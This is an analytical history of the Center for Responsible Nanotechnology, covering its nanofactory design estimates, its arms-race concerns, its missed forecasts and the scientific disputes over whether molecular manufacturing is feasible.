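# The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and the nanofactory arms race

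## The organisation and the technology it worried about

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) was a small American think tank that Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded in December 2002. It studied molecular manufacturing, a proposed method in which tiny computer-controlled machines would build products molecule by molecule. Treder and Phoenix expected the technology to lead to a desktop box that could make computers, tools, weapons and more boxes like itself. Nobody has built one, though they thought the first might be ten or twenty years away, perhaps less. They thought the worst likely result was an arms race ending in war.

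### What the machines would do

Most factories melt, cut, mix or press matter trillions of atoms at a time. In molecular manufacturing, a small mechanical device would instead hold a reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen spot on the workpiece and let it bond there. Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, summarised the idea as forming "precise molecular structures under direct mechanical guidance". Other writers call it "molecular nanotechnology" (MNT) or "atomically precise manufacturing" (APM), and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the risks, treats the terms as rough synonyms.

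CRN had something more demanding in mind than moving single atoms about, which laboratories could already do. Treder (2004), in *Accurately Describing a Technology That Does Not Yet Exist*, set five conditions:

- Operations are digital: each step clearly succeeds or clearly fails, so that all error-free copies of a design are identical.
- The building blocks form features between 1 and 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre).
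- The system can make devices that help to make its other products.
- A designer can specify a feature and leave the chemistry to the software.
- Errors are rare. One mistake in every billion to trillion operations might be good enough.

Treder conceded that nothing in 2004 met all five criteria, though each held for some existing technology. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include a system that builds with DNA, although Treder expected such a system to be a few orders of magnitude less powerful than one that builds with diamond-like carbon.

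The basic machine in these schemes is the assembler, a molecular-scale device that can build other machines, including copies of itself. One assembler is of little use because it can only make very small things. A nanofactory therefore holds a great many assemblers inside one self-contained machine and joins what they make. Phoenix described the process in an article for the Federation of American Scientists, *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). Each assembler spends a few hours building a "nanoblock", which is just big enough to hold a motor, a computer or another assembler. Simple robotics then push the blocks together with a single motion. Joining small parts into larger ones in stages, until they form a full-sized product, is called convergent assembly. A product designer would work with a stock of tested blocks and ignore the atoms, much as a programmer ignores transistors. Freitas and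 Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace Phoenix's design back to earlier nanofactory schemes by Merkle and by the engineer Eric Drexler.

A nanofactory would run on ordinary supplies. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that wants to build one, lists natural gas, propane or acetylene as the main raw material, along with traces of a few other elements, electric power and some means of cooling. Because nanofactories could make more nanofactories, production capacity could grow exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. A factory that copied itself in a day could yield a billion factories in a month, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), notes the charity evaluator took for a study of catastrophic risks.

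Government funding for nanotechnology went mostly into nanomaterials, such as particles, coatings and fabrics that behave in new ways because their parts are so small, rather than into the advanced technology that worried CRN. Treder often used stain-resistant trousers as an example. Such materials can be toxic, and Phoenix thought their risks comparable to those of other new materials. CRN's press release *CRN publishes list of future nanotech dangers* (April 2003) listed eleven risks of the advanced technology and distinguished it from the nanomaterials in the news. Some confusion between the two persisted, and the word "nanotechnology" in CRN's own name added to it.

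### Where the idea came from

The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in a 1959 lecture that people could make tools small enough to build things with atomic precision. Drexler took the idea much further in his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described universal assemblers that could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, end hunger and perhaps make immortality possible. He followed it with *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical study of the machinery and chemistry. Treder thought that publishing the popular book first had done lasting damage, because many of Drexler's critics had read only that book and considered him a dreamer. Drexler believed that assemblers needed no new science, only a large engineering project on the scale of the moon landing. According to a workshop paper in the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004),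 he lobbied the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative to include assemblers.

CRN inherited the reputation of the idea it took up. Its early papers used the term "molecular nanotechnology", but around the middle of 2003 Treder and Phoenix noticed that serious researchers associated it with robots in the bloodstream. By the end of the year they had mostly switched to "molecular manufacturing".

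### Two volunteers

Phoenix took Drexler's nanotechnology class at Stanford in 1988, according to the biography at Nanotechnology Now, and then worked for six years as a software engineer. Treder came from business. They knew each other by e-mail. In about the spring of 2002, Phoenix sent Treder some research on how quickly molecular manufacturing might develop, and Treder replied under the subject line "Holy hell!" The Semiconductor Digest profile *Voices from the grass roots call for responsible nano policy* (2003) describes this exchange and says that the two had still never met in May 2003, five months after founding an organisation together.

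The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology announced itself in January 2003 as an affiliate of World Care, an international charity, with headquarters in New York. It never had much money. Its homepage in November 2007 described it as completely dependent on small grants and individual contributions. The founders took no pay and gave up professional careers for the work, as they told the futurist who interviewed them for Cascio (2006), *Revolution in a Box*. (Cascio was a friendly questioner, and disclosed being a member of CRN's expert Task Force.)

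Two papers came out in that first month. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) argued that a fairly large, self-contained and centrally controlled factory would avoid most of the dangers people feared. CRN's later plan for a nanofactory that makes only approved designs grew from this idea. In *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology*, Treder (2003) argued against people who wanted the research stopped.

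That summer, Phoenix set out the whole case in a short article for the *Public Interest Report* of the Federation of American Scientists, a group with a long history in arms control. A daily weblog followed in January 2004. The blogger who introduces the pair in Howard (2005), *Blogging responsibly*, thought they had far more influence than their number would suggest.

In February 2005 they got an official hearing. Congress had ordered a review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, and the reviewing committee wanted to know whether anyone could really manufacture things at the molecular scale. At the committee's request, CRN presented an early version of Phoenix's *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*. The paper lays out three milestones:

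1. Digital control of precise molecular assembly, which Phoenix considered almost achieved.
2. Systems that can build more systems like themselves.
3. Systems that can combine their output into large products.

The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) records that the committee held a workshop of experts that month to examine the technical evidence. According to one observer's account, Keiper (2005), *Molecular manufacturing*, three technical presentations closed the formal programme on 10 February, and a rambling, inconclusive discussion took up the rest of the day. A request to appear is evidence that the committee took the question seriously, but not that it agreed with CRN.

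*CRN at Five Years Old* (Treder, February 2008) is the last major review of the organisation's work. It gives a cheerful account of the past and looks ahead to choosing goals for the next five years.

CRN's later history is less clear. Treder left to work full-time for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank on the social effects of new technology. Hughes (2011), in *Big Changes Afoot for the IEET in 2012*, wrote that Treder was stepping down there after three years as managing director, which puts the move at about the end of 2008. A short biography from Aging Analytics, *Mike Treder*, lists six years as CRN's executive director, which fits that date. But Phoenix still appeared as CRN's director of research in GiveWell's notes of August 2014, and the website was still up in June 2020, when the Internet Archive copied a page of it. CRN probably lost its full-time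 director around the end of 2008 and then faded, with no firm closing date.

### What CRN believed

CRN published its founding positions early in 2003, and Treder's five-year review goes through them one at a time. In paraphrase:

- Everyone can benefit from nanotechnology if people use it well.
- Unwise use can be very dangerous.
- There are safe ways to use nanofactories.
- Nobody can prevent the technology, so people had better study it.
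- Good use will take careful policy, and no simple policy will do.
- The matter is urgent, because nanofactories may arrive within a decade.

In a 2003 paper on precaution, Treder distinguished two forms of the Precautionary Principle. The strict form forbids any action that might cause harm. The active form requires people to look for the least risky option they can carry out, and to take responsibility for the results. Treder rejected the strict form because it leaves out the risks of doing nothing: serious problems might go unsolved, and less careful people might develop the technology first, leaving the rest of the world knowing too little about it to respond. Because CRN thought molecular manufacturing was dangerous, it wanted the technology developed as fast as safety allowed.

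That would be perverse if a ban could work, but Treder thought it could not, because the enabling tools would come out of ordinary biology, electronics and medicine, and no country would risk letting another get there first. Treder cited nuclear weapons as the precedent, calling non-proliferation more or less successful but pointing out that many nations had gained a nuclear capability anyway. The comparison also offers some support for a ban. In the same year Phoenix wrote that a fairly small international effort had kept control of various aspects of nuclear technology, because it has only a few uses. If a ban on nanofactories is hopeless, it must be because they are much more useful than nuclear technology and much easier to hide.

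In 2008 Treder saw no reason to drop CRN's claim that the world would probably need some restrictions everywhere, which was still among its most controversial. Treder allowed that CRN might be wrong to think a hands-off approach would be too dangerous. CRN also wanted administrative systems in place before the technology was complete, a goal Treder described as "arguably unachievable". Treder wrote that unless CRN could show that nanofactories were coming soon, its other positions might be of academic interest only. The founders had by then moved their forecast back by about five years.

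### Why grey goo came low on the list

In 2003, the best-known danger of nanotechnology was grey goo. In Drexler's 1986 scenario, as the University of Toronto Magazine retells it, microscopic self-copying machines drift on the wind, feed on whatever they land on and consume every living thing on Earth. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) brought swarms of tiny robots to a mass audience. In December 2003 the *New York Times Magazine* ran an article on grey goo, and CRN responded the same day with a press release, *Gray Goo Is A Small Issue* (2003).

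CRN's answer was that copying is the easy part. A nanofactory sits on a table, takes in prepared chemicals and can no more run wild than a lathe can. To become goo, a machine would have to live outdoors and feed itself. When GiveWell spoke to Phoenix in 2014, Phoenix listed what that would require:

- a nanofactory shrunk until it is mobile
- an equally small and mobile unit to process raw material
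- a small, efficient computer in every machine
- a system for harvesting material from the surroundings
- a size too small for anyone to clean up easily

A machine missing any of the working parts would not function as grey goo. Building all of them would be hard and would serve no practical purpose.

The argument is convincing as far as accidents are concerned. Drexler had come to much the same view, and wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, in Times Higher Education, that studies of molecular manufacturing had begun discarding small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier. But CRN oversimplified slightly when it declared in the December release that manufacturers will not use replicating assemblers. In an article that summer, Phoenix had described a self-copying assembler as a milestone on the way to the nanofactory. The two statements are compatible if the early assembler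 can run only on prepared chemicals. In that case the assembler can still copy itself, and the safety comes from what it is fed and where it is kept.

The list shows only that making goo deliberately would be difficult. CRN conceded in the release that physics does not seem to rule goo out, and Phoenix thought in 2014 that somebody would probably try to make it eventually. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* also says that goo would have to be designed deliberately, and that it is highly uncertain whether anyone could do it at all.

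War ranked above goo because a weapon does not have to copy itself if the factory at home can copy itself and then make weapons by the million. One of Phoenix's examples was a mosquito-like machine that delivers a deadly substance. It needs no harvesting system or blueprint of itself, and armies would want it, whereas they would not want goo. Phoenix therefore expected such weapons to arrive well before goo became a realistic possibility. Ordinary misuse also ranked above goo for similar reasons. Criminals and terrorists would gain from smaller and more capable products, and governments and neighbours would gain from cheap devices for spying on people.

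### The argument in brief

In a 2003 article for the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing is possible and that someone will very probably develop it within three decades, perhaps within one, because armies and industries will want it and the tools for building it improve every year. Once a first assembler works, a nanofactory could follow in well under a year, and manufacturing capacity could then double within hours, leaving almost no time to adjust. Rivals could not track each other's new weapons, so the arms race would be unstable, and whoever got ahead would be tempted to strike first. Phoenix argued that prohibition would fail and uncontrolled spread would arm criminals and terrorists, so the safest course may be a single international programme that distributes nanofactories widely, with built-in technical limits and an international administration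 to oversee them. Setting this up could take more than a decade, so Phoenix wanted governments to start before the technology exists.

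## Why CRN expected nanofactories to arrive suddenly

CRN expected sudden progress only near the end, after somebody had built a machine that could copy itself. Phoenix thought that researchers could work towards molecular manufacturing in small steps until then, starting from techniques that laboratories already had in 2005. Whether the last stage would be sudden depends mostly on how fast such machines could multiply and how much engineering would remain after the first one worked.

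### Why small tools could copy themselves

In *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, Phoenix called the three milestones basic, exponential and integrated. At the basic stage, the tools make very little product. One of Phoenix's examples was Liao and Seeman's machine made of DNA, which joins other DNA strands in an order the experimenter chooses. Tools like this might make sensors or small quantities of drugs.

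Nothing about the basic stage is sudden. The jump comes with the exponential stage, when tools start to build more tools, and Phoenix used a scaling argument to show how large it could be. He defined a tool's relative productivity as the speed at which it can make its own mass of product. Suppose an engineer shrinks a tool to a tenth of its length:

- Its mass falls with its volume, by a factor of 10³, or 1,000.
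- It works about ten times as fast, because its parts move at the same speed over a tenth of the distance.
- It still places one atom at a time, so it places ten times as much material per second.

A tool that produces ten times the output with a thousandth of the mass is 10,000 times as productive per unit of mass. In general, this relative productivity rises as the inverse fourth power of the tool's size.

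Phoenix's example starts with a 2 kg scanning probe microscope, an instrument that can move single atoms with a very fine tip. It places ten carbon atoms a second, each with a mass of about 2×10⁻²⁶ kg. Phoenix then imagines the same tool a million times smaller.

| | Microscope | Same tool, a million times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 cm | 100 nanometres |
| Mass | 2 kg | 2×10⁻¹⁸ kg |
| Atoms placed per second | 10 | 10 million |
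| Mass placed per second | 2×10⁻²⁵ kg | 2×10⁻¹⁹ kg |
| Time to place its own mass | 10²⁵ seconds | 10 seconds |

The microscope would need roughly 300 million billion years. Phoenix's paper gives 10²⁶ seconds for the microscope and 100 seconds for the small tool, but both figures are ten times too high for his inputs. His conclusion still holds, because the ratio between the two times is still 10²⁴ and the corrected time for the small tool, 10 seconds, is more favourable. He also had plenty of room for error, since he thought even 10,000 seconds would make a very worthwhile technology. He noted that an inkjet printer takes about that long to print its own weight in ink.

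The fourth-power law, however, holds only because both the large and the small tool place single atoms. If a large machine handles proportionately large parts, as most factory machines do, shrinking it to a tenth of its length makes it only about ten times as productive for its mass. The law therefore explains why building atom by atom is hopeless with large tools and might be practical with small ones, but it does not show that a nanofactory would outperform an ordinary factory by a factor anywhere near 10²⁴. The example also requires ten million operations a second, about ten times the rate of the fastest known enzymes.

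### A nanofactory on paper

A single assembler placing a million atoms a second would take more than a billion years to make a gram of material. A nanofactory would therefore use a great many of them, and Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, worked out how they might fit together. Treder, in *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, called the study the most comprehensive examination of nanofactory architecture yet produced. The 84-page paper assumes that a working assembler, which Phoenix here calls a fabricator, already exists, though whether the chemistry would allow one was a separate dispute.

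In the design, each assembler builds one nanoblock, a cube 200 nanometres wide with room for about 1.4 billion atoms. Machinery joins eight blocks into a block twice as wide, then joins eight of those, and so on. After 19 rounds, this produces a cube 10.5 cm wide that weighs up to 4 kg. The factory would be about a metre square and half a metre high but would weigh less than 10 kg, because most of it is empty space or channels for coolant.

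Joining blocks takes little time, so the pace depends on how long one assembler needs to make one block. Phoenix based his estimate of that time on a design by Ralph Merkle that would need 28 hours to place a billion atoms. Merkle's assembler received its instructions as pressure pulses through a fluid, and Merkle calculated that its internal machinery could run ten times faster without that limit. At that speed, an assembler would make a block in about three hours, placing some 130,000 atoms a second, far below the ten million a second in the scaling example. Phoenix called the three-hour estimate "plausible, though not defensible".

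The factory weighs about twice as much as the most it can make in one cycle, and copying it needs an extra cycle to replace blocks that background radiation has spoiled. Phoenix therefore estimated three or four cycles for a copy, which is nine to twelve hours. (His overview gives fifteen.)

Heat was a serious problem. Phoenix estimated that the machine would use 140 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of product, so making 4 kg in three hours would release about 200 kilowatts of heat. He proposed pumping nearly two litres a second of fluid, full of tiny capsules of ice, through channels a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) wide. To keep the pressure down, he divided the factory into eight slabs and cooled each one separately. The energy figure is uncertain because nobody can calculate the friction inside an assembler that hasn't been designed, although Phoenix rounded his total up generously.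 By 2005 CRN expected a newer design by Drexler and John Burch to be significantly more efficient, according to a press release reproduced in Bradbury's *Moving closer to "real" molecular manufacturing*.

Phoenix dealt with radiation damage by adding spares. In every three-hour cycle, background radiation would knock out about ten billion assemblers, a tiny fraction of the total but enough to jam the machine if nothing replaced them. He used nine units where eight would do at each of the first four rounds of joining. This adds about 60 per cent to the mass of the assemblers and makes the whole factory very unlikely to fail in any one year.

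Spares protect well against random damage but do little about a design mistake, because every spare contains the same mistake. The blogger selenite0 criticised the paper in September 2004, and Phoenix replied that mechanical breakdowns would be extremely rare unless the automation was badly designed, in which case engineers could correct it. selenite0 answered that nobody can prevent every error, and expected trouble particularly from contaminants in the raw material, reactive molecules leaking into the vacuum, and fragments of experimental products. A reliable machine therefore has to cope with errors once they occur. Phoenix's design does this for radiation but does not address contamination in any detail.

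### How far the doubling could go

The figure of a billion factories in a month, from GiveWell's notes, assumes that each factory copies itself once a day, so after 30 days one factory has become 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. Freitas and Merkle compared this kind of growth with that of ordinary industry. A machine shop might take months to a year to reproduce itself, so the 20 doublings needed to multiply a stock of machines about a millionfold would take 2 to 20 years, by which time the first machines could be nearly obsolete.

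CRN sometimes claimed faster growth than its own design allowed. In the interview with Cascio, Treder and Phoenix said that someone with one nanofactory could build thousands more in a day or less. That takes at least ten doublings, so each nanofactory would have to copy itself in less than two and a half hours. At Phoenix's figure of nine to twelve hours per copy, ten doublings would take four or five days.

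Nanofactories would still arrive very suddenly if assemblers worked ten times more slowly than Phoenix assumed. A copy would take about four or five days, and a billion factories would take about four or five months. A larger difficulty than slow copying is that a factory that copies itself does not also copy the surroundings it depends on.

Energy is the easiest of these to check. Phoenix estimated that manufacturing, with cooling, would take 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, and calculated that a one-gigawatt power station could power the production of about 12,000 eight-kilogram factories a day. If the number of factories doubled daily, production would reach that limit in about two weeks. Continuing to double on the thirtieth day would mean producing half a billion factories, which would take the output of about 42,000 such power stations.

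CRN answered that nanofactories could build their own solar collectors. Treder and Phoenix told Cascio that within a few days a collector would produce as much energy as it took to make. Growth could then continue, but its pace would depend on the collectors rather than the factories. Phoenix allowed four square miles of collectors for each gigawatt, so the thirtieth day's production would need an area about the size of California. If everything else works, thousands of factories within a few weeks is believable, but a billion in a month is not.

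Raw material needs are harder to assess because they depend on an assembler that does not exist. GiveWell's notes of the 2014 conversation include the condition that the factory has the necessary feedstock. Phoenix acknowledged in 2003 that very pure, complex chemicals can cost thousands of dollars a gram. Even at $1,000 a gram, an eight-kilogram factory would contain $8 million of feedstock. He expected simple chemicals to be enough, since the factory would do its own final purification. He also thought it could build compact chemical plants to supply itself, and that for some military and medical equipment the price would hardly matter. That last point is probably true, but it supports expecting a few costly factories that make special equipment, rather than a large number of cheap ones.

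The factories would also have to copy their cooling equipment. Phoenix told selenite0 that the coolant would circulate through a rather large cooling plant, and admitted that he had not calculated its mass. selenite0 replied that a new factory is useless without its power supply and cooling plant, so the copying time should include them, and the nanofactory itself would probably account for only a small part of the total. The estimate of nine to twelve hours covers only the nanofactory, and the time to copy the rest has yet to be worked out.

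### From the first assembler to a working factory

Phoenix wrote the 2003 design largely to show that engineers would not need ten years to turn the first assembler into a factory. If they did, fast copying would not produce a sudden change. Earlier critics had argued that every new product and technique would need testing, which would spread the disruption over time. Phoenix cited a 1996 version of this argument by Kaehler and said that his own analysis cast doubt on it.

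He proposed designing the factory in advance. Apart from the assemblers, the nanofactory consists of mechanical parts, which engineers can simulate with some confidence. The layout is also very repetitive, since most rounds of joining use nearly the same machinery in different sizes. A team could therefore finish the plans for the factory and many of its products while chemists were still working on the first assembler.

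Once an assembler worked, it would build a slightly larger device, which would build one about twice as large, and so on through about 60 devices. Phoenix estimated that this would take 250 to 300 production cycles, or about 40 days, "if every design works correctly the first time". In the Federation of American Scientists article, he allowed a few months for building and debugging and so estimated well under a year. He gave an interviewer an estimate of about three months, according to Rawstern's *All About Bootstrapping* (2003).

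Forty days is a minimum, and debugging would add to it. To finish within a year, a team could average only about five days on each of the 60 devices. That may be reasonable for the later ones, since more than 40 of the steps only enlarge a factory whose basic module already works. The early devices would be harder. Phoenix admitted that inspecting the inside of a faulty device might be extremely difficult. He thought designers could allow for uncertainty by building in a small margin, such as slightly more cooling than necessary. selenite0 answered that simulations of a new technology always miss the "unknown unknowns", which cause the worst problems. Designers can add a margin only for quantities they know are uncertain.

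J. Storrs Hall expected a much slower start. In *The first nanofactories*, written for the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, he predicted unreliable machines that would need skilled scientists to carry out thousands of steps and would be lucky to copy themselves before breaking down. He compared owning one to owning ENIAC, the early electronic computer, in 1946, when decades of development still lay between it and a machine that ordinary people could use. The futurist Michael Anissimov replied, in an exchange excerpted in Futurismic's *How will the earliest nanofactories emerge?*, that difficulties with the basic technology would show up earlier, while people were working with single assemblers or small groups of them.

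Anissimov's reply is fair, but it changes the claim. If years of trouble come before the nanofactory, the countdown of under a year starts from the first reliable assembler rather than the first assembler of any kind. Anyone following the work would have those years as warning. CRN's case for surprise is strongest if the early work is secret or nobody takes it seriously.

Hall expected gradual progress followed by a sudden change. In a second post, the Foresight Institute's *Limited, expensive nanofactories*, he expected smooth improvement starting with 3D printers, with billion-dollar plants making desktop machines long before those machines could copy themselves. But he guessed that within a month of being able to build anything as complex as Anissimov's nanofactory, industry would be able to replace the whole infrastructure of the Earth. He thought the supply of designs would be the most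 important limit on getting there.

By 2014 Phoenix thought nanofactories might arrive either gradually or suddenly, depending on who developed them. He told GiveWell that hobbyists and academics working in the open might develop the technology piece by piece. One stage, with molecular motors that could build only microscopic things, might last five to ten years. He thought the need for strong and conductive materials could especially delay the exponential stage. He still considered a fast, secret government programme possible, and said it might take as little as ten years and give no warning.

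### Would products take time anyway?

A finished nanofactory can make only what somebody has designed. Cascio made this point to CRN when Treder and Phoenix talked of worldwide surveillance and easy spaceflight. He said such projects are hard for reasons other than a shortage of good parts, and that resolving questions of design, power and scale would take substantial time and effort.

CRN replied that much of the time spent on design today results from slow, expensive manufacturing. Engineers repeatedly check a design because a failed prototype sets them back months. If they could make one in a few hours, they could skip much of the analysis, test it and fix what went wrong. Treder and Phoenix asked Cascio to imagine how quickly spaceflight would progress if private rocket builders could each fly a new unmanned craft every day instead of waiting three months or more.

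CRN's best example was computer chips. An ASIC is a chip made to order for one purpose. A mistake in its design can cost millions of dollars and delay the chip by months, so a team may spend months checking for errors. An FPGA is a general-purpose chip that a designer can reconfigure in seconds, and one person can design for it in a week or two. CRN said nanofactories would make designing physical products more like working with FPGAs.

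The comparison works well for simple products made from tested nanoblocks. An FPGA designer can tolerate mistakes because the chip underneath already works, and a stock of reliable blocks would offer the same advantage. The comparison is less useful for complicated products. For decades, programmers have been able to build and test a new version almost immediately, but large programs still take years. Phoenix conceded in 2003 that he expected products as complex as modern software to have about as many bugs. CRN also told Cascio that fast prototyping would save less time on safety-critical systems.

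Cascio's objection holds for a global surveillance network, but much less for a better version of something that already exists. Copying an existing aircraft part or computer in stronger material needs little new design, and a country could have the plans ready in advance. In the first few months, nanofactories would probably make very large numbers of fairly familiar things. The more exotic products on CRN's list would come later.

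### The falling cost of trying

CRN also expected developing the first assembler to become much cheaper. In the 2003 article, Phoenix estimated that a successful programme would take several years and perhaps billions of dollars at the time, but that a decade later it might cost only $100 million, which many companies and countries could afford. If the technology was not already widely available by then, he expected laboratories around the world to develop it, and thought it would be almost impossible to control.

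He told Rawstern that by 2010 computers would be faster, microscopes would show and handle smaller things, and theorists would have settled much of the chemistry. Researchers who began then would therefore know from the start what they had to do and could succeed for "well under a billion dollars". These advances would make research cheaper, but neither account breaks down the cost, so the $100 million figure is a guess at how fast the price would fall. The Foresight Institute's *Advanced nanofactories in twenty years* reports that Freitas later expected a nanofactory to take 20 years of research and about $1 billion.

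Cheaper tools do not help much if nobody wants to fund the project. In 2014, just after the decade in his forecast ended, Phoenix told GiveWell that the whole field was spending about $1 million a year, unless somebody was running a secret programme.

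## The forecast dates, the dispute over feasibility and the outcome

CRN based its call for urgent action on a forecast. In *A Time to Prepare*, Treder (2005) wrote that general-purpose molecular manufacturing might exist by 2010, likely would by 2015 and almost certainly would by 2020. In the five-year review of February 2008, Treder replaced each date with a range ending five years later. Phoenix had been more cautious in the 2003 article for the Federation of American Scientists. He had "very little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades, and thought it might take only ten years.

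| Forecast | Might exist | Likely or plausible | Almost certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 2003 | by 2013 | no date | by 2033 |
| Treder, January 2005 | by 2010 | by 2015 | by 2020 |
| Treder, February 2008 | by 2010 to 2015 | by 2015 to 2020 | by 2020 to 2025 |

The last of Treder's dates passed at the end of 2025, and nobody has built a nanofactory or the assembler that would have to come first. Only Phoenix's date, 2033, is still in the future. CRN was almost certain about 2020 and then about 2025, and was wrong both times. Those errors count against it more than its less confident forecasts do, because a forecast that something might happen can't really fail, and a forecast that something is likely will sometimes fail through bad luck.

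CRN pushed back its forecast even before the original dates had proved wrong. In January 2005, it was almost certain that nanofactories would arrive within 15 years. Three years later, the latest date in its new range was 17 years away. Treder was encouraged by his belief that mainstream scientists were moving their estimates earlier, from "never" to the end of the century, then to 2050 at the earliest, and then to about 2030. The review cites no survey to support this.

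CRN also sounded less sure on other occasions. Announcing a set of scenarios about nanofactories, Treder called a 15-year time frame "arguably optimistic" but "by no means outrageous", according to ScienceBlog's *scenario series depicts nanotech revolution*. Fifteen years from then was the early 2020s, about when CRN, in its revised forecast, considered the technology almost certain to exist.

Others in the field were just as hopeful. Freitas and Merkle quote Treder's report from a March 2004 conference, where the head of the nanotechnology company Zyvex announced a ten-year plan to build a molecular assembler and admitted that the company's earlier plan had been even more ambitious.

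Treder qualified the 2005 forecast with the words "assuming the theory works", and added that nobody had found a problem with the theory yet. Several prominent scientists thought they had found problems with it.

### Smalley's fingers and Jones's shaking parts

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, was the best-known critic. In a 2001 article for *Scientific American*, he pictured an assembler as a robot that picks up atoms and puts them in place. He argued that up to about 15 atoms near the site of a reaction affect one another, so the robot would have to control all of them at once, and there is no room for that many fingers (the "fat fingers" problem). He also argued that the atoms would bond to the fingers and would not come off (the "sticky fingers" problem).

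Drexler replied, in an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, that nobody had proposed fingers and that enzymes build molecules without them. He said an assembler would hold one reactive molecule and press it against the right spot, where the two would react by ordinary chemistry. Smalley then questioned what such a machine could make, arguing that enzymes work in water and that chemistry in water cannot produce materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his machines would work without a solvent. Phoenix had already pointed out that living cells make minerals, including magnetite and silica, in water.

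Years later, Drexler still thought that Smalley had attacked a device nobody proposed. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler admitted using the term "universal assembler" in a section heading of *Engines of Creation*, but pointed out that the book also says assemblers could not build everything that could exist. That defence is fair, but Drexler also promised machines able to build almost anything, which encourages the misreading.

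Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield who wrote *Soft Machines* (2004), was more worried about the engineering. Heat makes everything at the nanometre scale shake constantly, and surfaces that small cling to each other. Cells use floppy molecules that exploit both effects. Jones thought that gears and bearings shrunk to that size would have to work against both effects. He also questioned whether tiny diamond parts would keep their shape and how much energy they would lose to friction. Drexler's answer in *Nanosystems* was to use very stiff materials, in which the shaking moves each part only slightly, and to keep the machinery clean and dry.

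Despite their dispute, Drexler and Jones both preferred to start with soft, biological materials. Drexler's plan in 2015 began with a sort of 3D printer made of biomolecules and working in liquid, which would build better machines until engineers could do without the liquid. Jones doubted the last step. He saw no clear way to get from soft machines to hard ones, though he could not rule out such a transition on technical grounds. Drexler conceded that he had not written much about it.

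If Smalley was right, assemblers were impossible and CRN's fears were unfounded. Jones's doubts allowed for some kind of molecular manufacturing eventually, but they were a stronger objection to CRN's timetable, because getting from the DNA machines of 2005 to Phoenix's nanofactory would take a long period of research whose steps no one had worked out.

### Theory without experiment

Outsiders had for years wanted someone to settle whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Nelson and Shipbaugh (1995), in *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, a study for the research organisation RAND, recommended a careful and objective assessment, partly to guard against a surprise from a foreign country.

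Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering were dismissive in 2004, saying they knew of no peer-reviewed work suggesting that such machines were possible. But they had not searched thoroughly. GiveWell found only two relevant pages in their report, which cited the exchange between Drexler and Smalley, a paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of one Harvard chemist.

The National Research Council's 2006 review, for which CRN had given evidence, covered the question in four pages. The committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations but would not rely on them. It said that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions such manufacturing systems could carry out, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. The committee thought Drexler's questions were hard to judge because they fell outside both ordinary science, which looks for new knowledge,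 and ordinary engineering, which designs things that people can build fairly soon.

CRN's argument for sudden change needed numbers for those four things. Phoenix estimated that his nanofactory would copy itself in nine to twelve hours, assuming that an assembler could place some 130,000 atoms a second with very few mistakes. An assembler a thousand times slower would need more than a year to copy the same factory. It would still vindicate Drexler against Smalley, but it would not start the kind of arms race that CRN feared.

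The committee recommended funding experiments to test the theory, which supporters found encouraging. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* called the result "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC" and expressed hope that federal money would follow.

### Had CRN won the argument?

Two years later, Treder wrote in a review that on feasibility "CRN and our allies apparently have won the argument". As evidence, he listed advances in related technologies and observed that claims of impossibility had "faded into the background".

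CRN could reasonably dispute claims that the technology was physically impossible. Smalley, who died in 2005, had not persuaded even all the sceptics. Jones, for one, did not consider Smalley's exchange with Drexler decisive. But the most careful official review had just left open whether the machines would work, and Jones was still publishing criticisms in 2008. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the question in 2015, it found no scientific consensus and no generally accepted proof or refutation.

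Treder may not have noticed that declaring victory on feasibility also made CRN's forecast easier to prove wrong. The 2005 forecast applied only if the theory was right, so an error in the theory would not have made the forecast wrong. Once CRN treated feasibility as nearly settled, a missed date could only count against the timetable.

### What Open Philanthropy found in 2014 and 2015

Open Philanthropy investigated whether the risks deserved a donor's money, and GiveWell published the findings in June 2015. The investigation was deliberately shallow and consisted mainly of conversations with five people: Phoenix, Drexler, Jones, the physicist Philip Moriarty and Adam Marblestone, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also advised Open Philanthropy. Nick Beckstead, who wrote up the findings, disclosed that he had once worked with Drexler.

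Most of them found some form of molecular manufacturing plausible in principle. Marblestone said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014) that it seems compatible with known physics and that nobody had disproved the basic idea, though many of Drexler's specific proposals might be wrong. Moriarty thought it would work only for a limited range of materials.

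They disagreed more about timing. Phoenix and Drexler thought that a dangerous version might be possible within a decade if somebody paid for it and researchers agreed on a route. Drexler did not expect nanofactories within ten years without a focused effort. Marblestone considered it "extremely unlikely" that the serious risks would arise in that time. The ten years have now passed without nanofactories or the serious risks, as Drexler and Marblestone expected.

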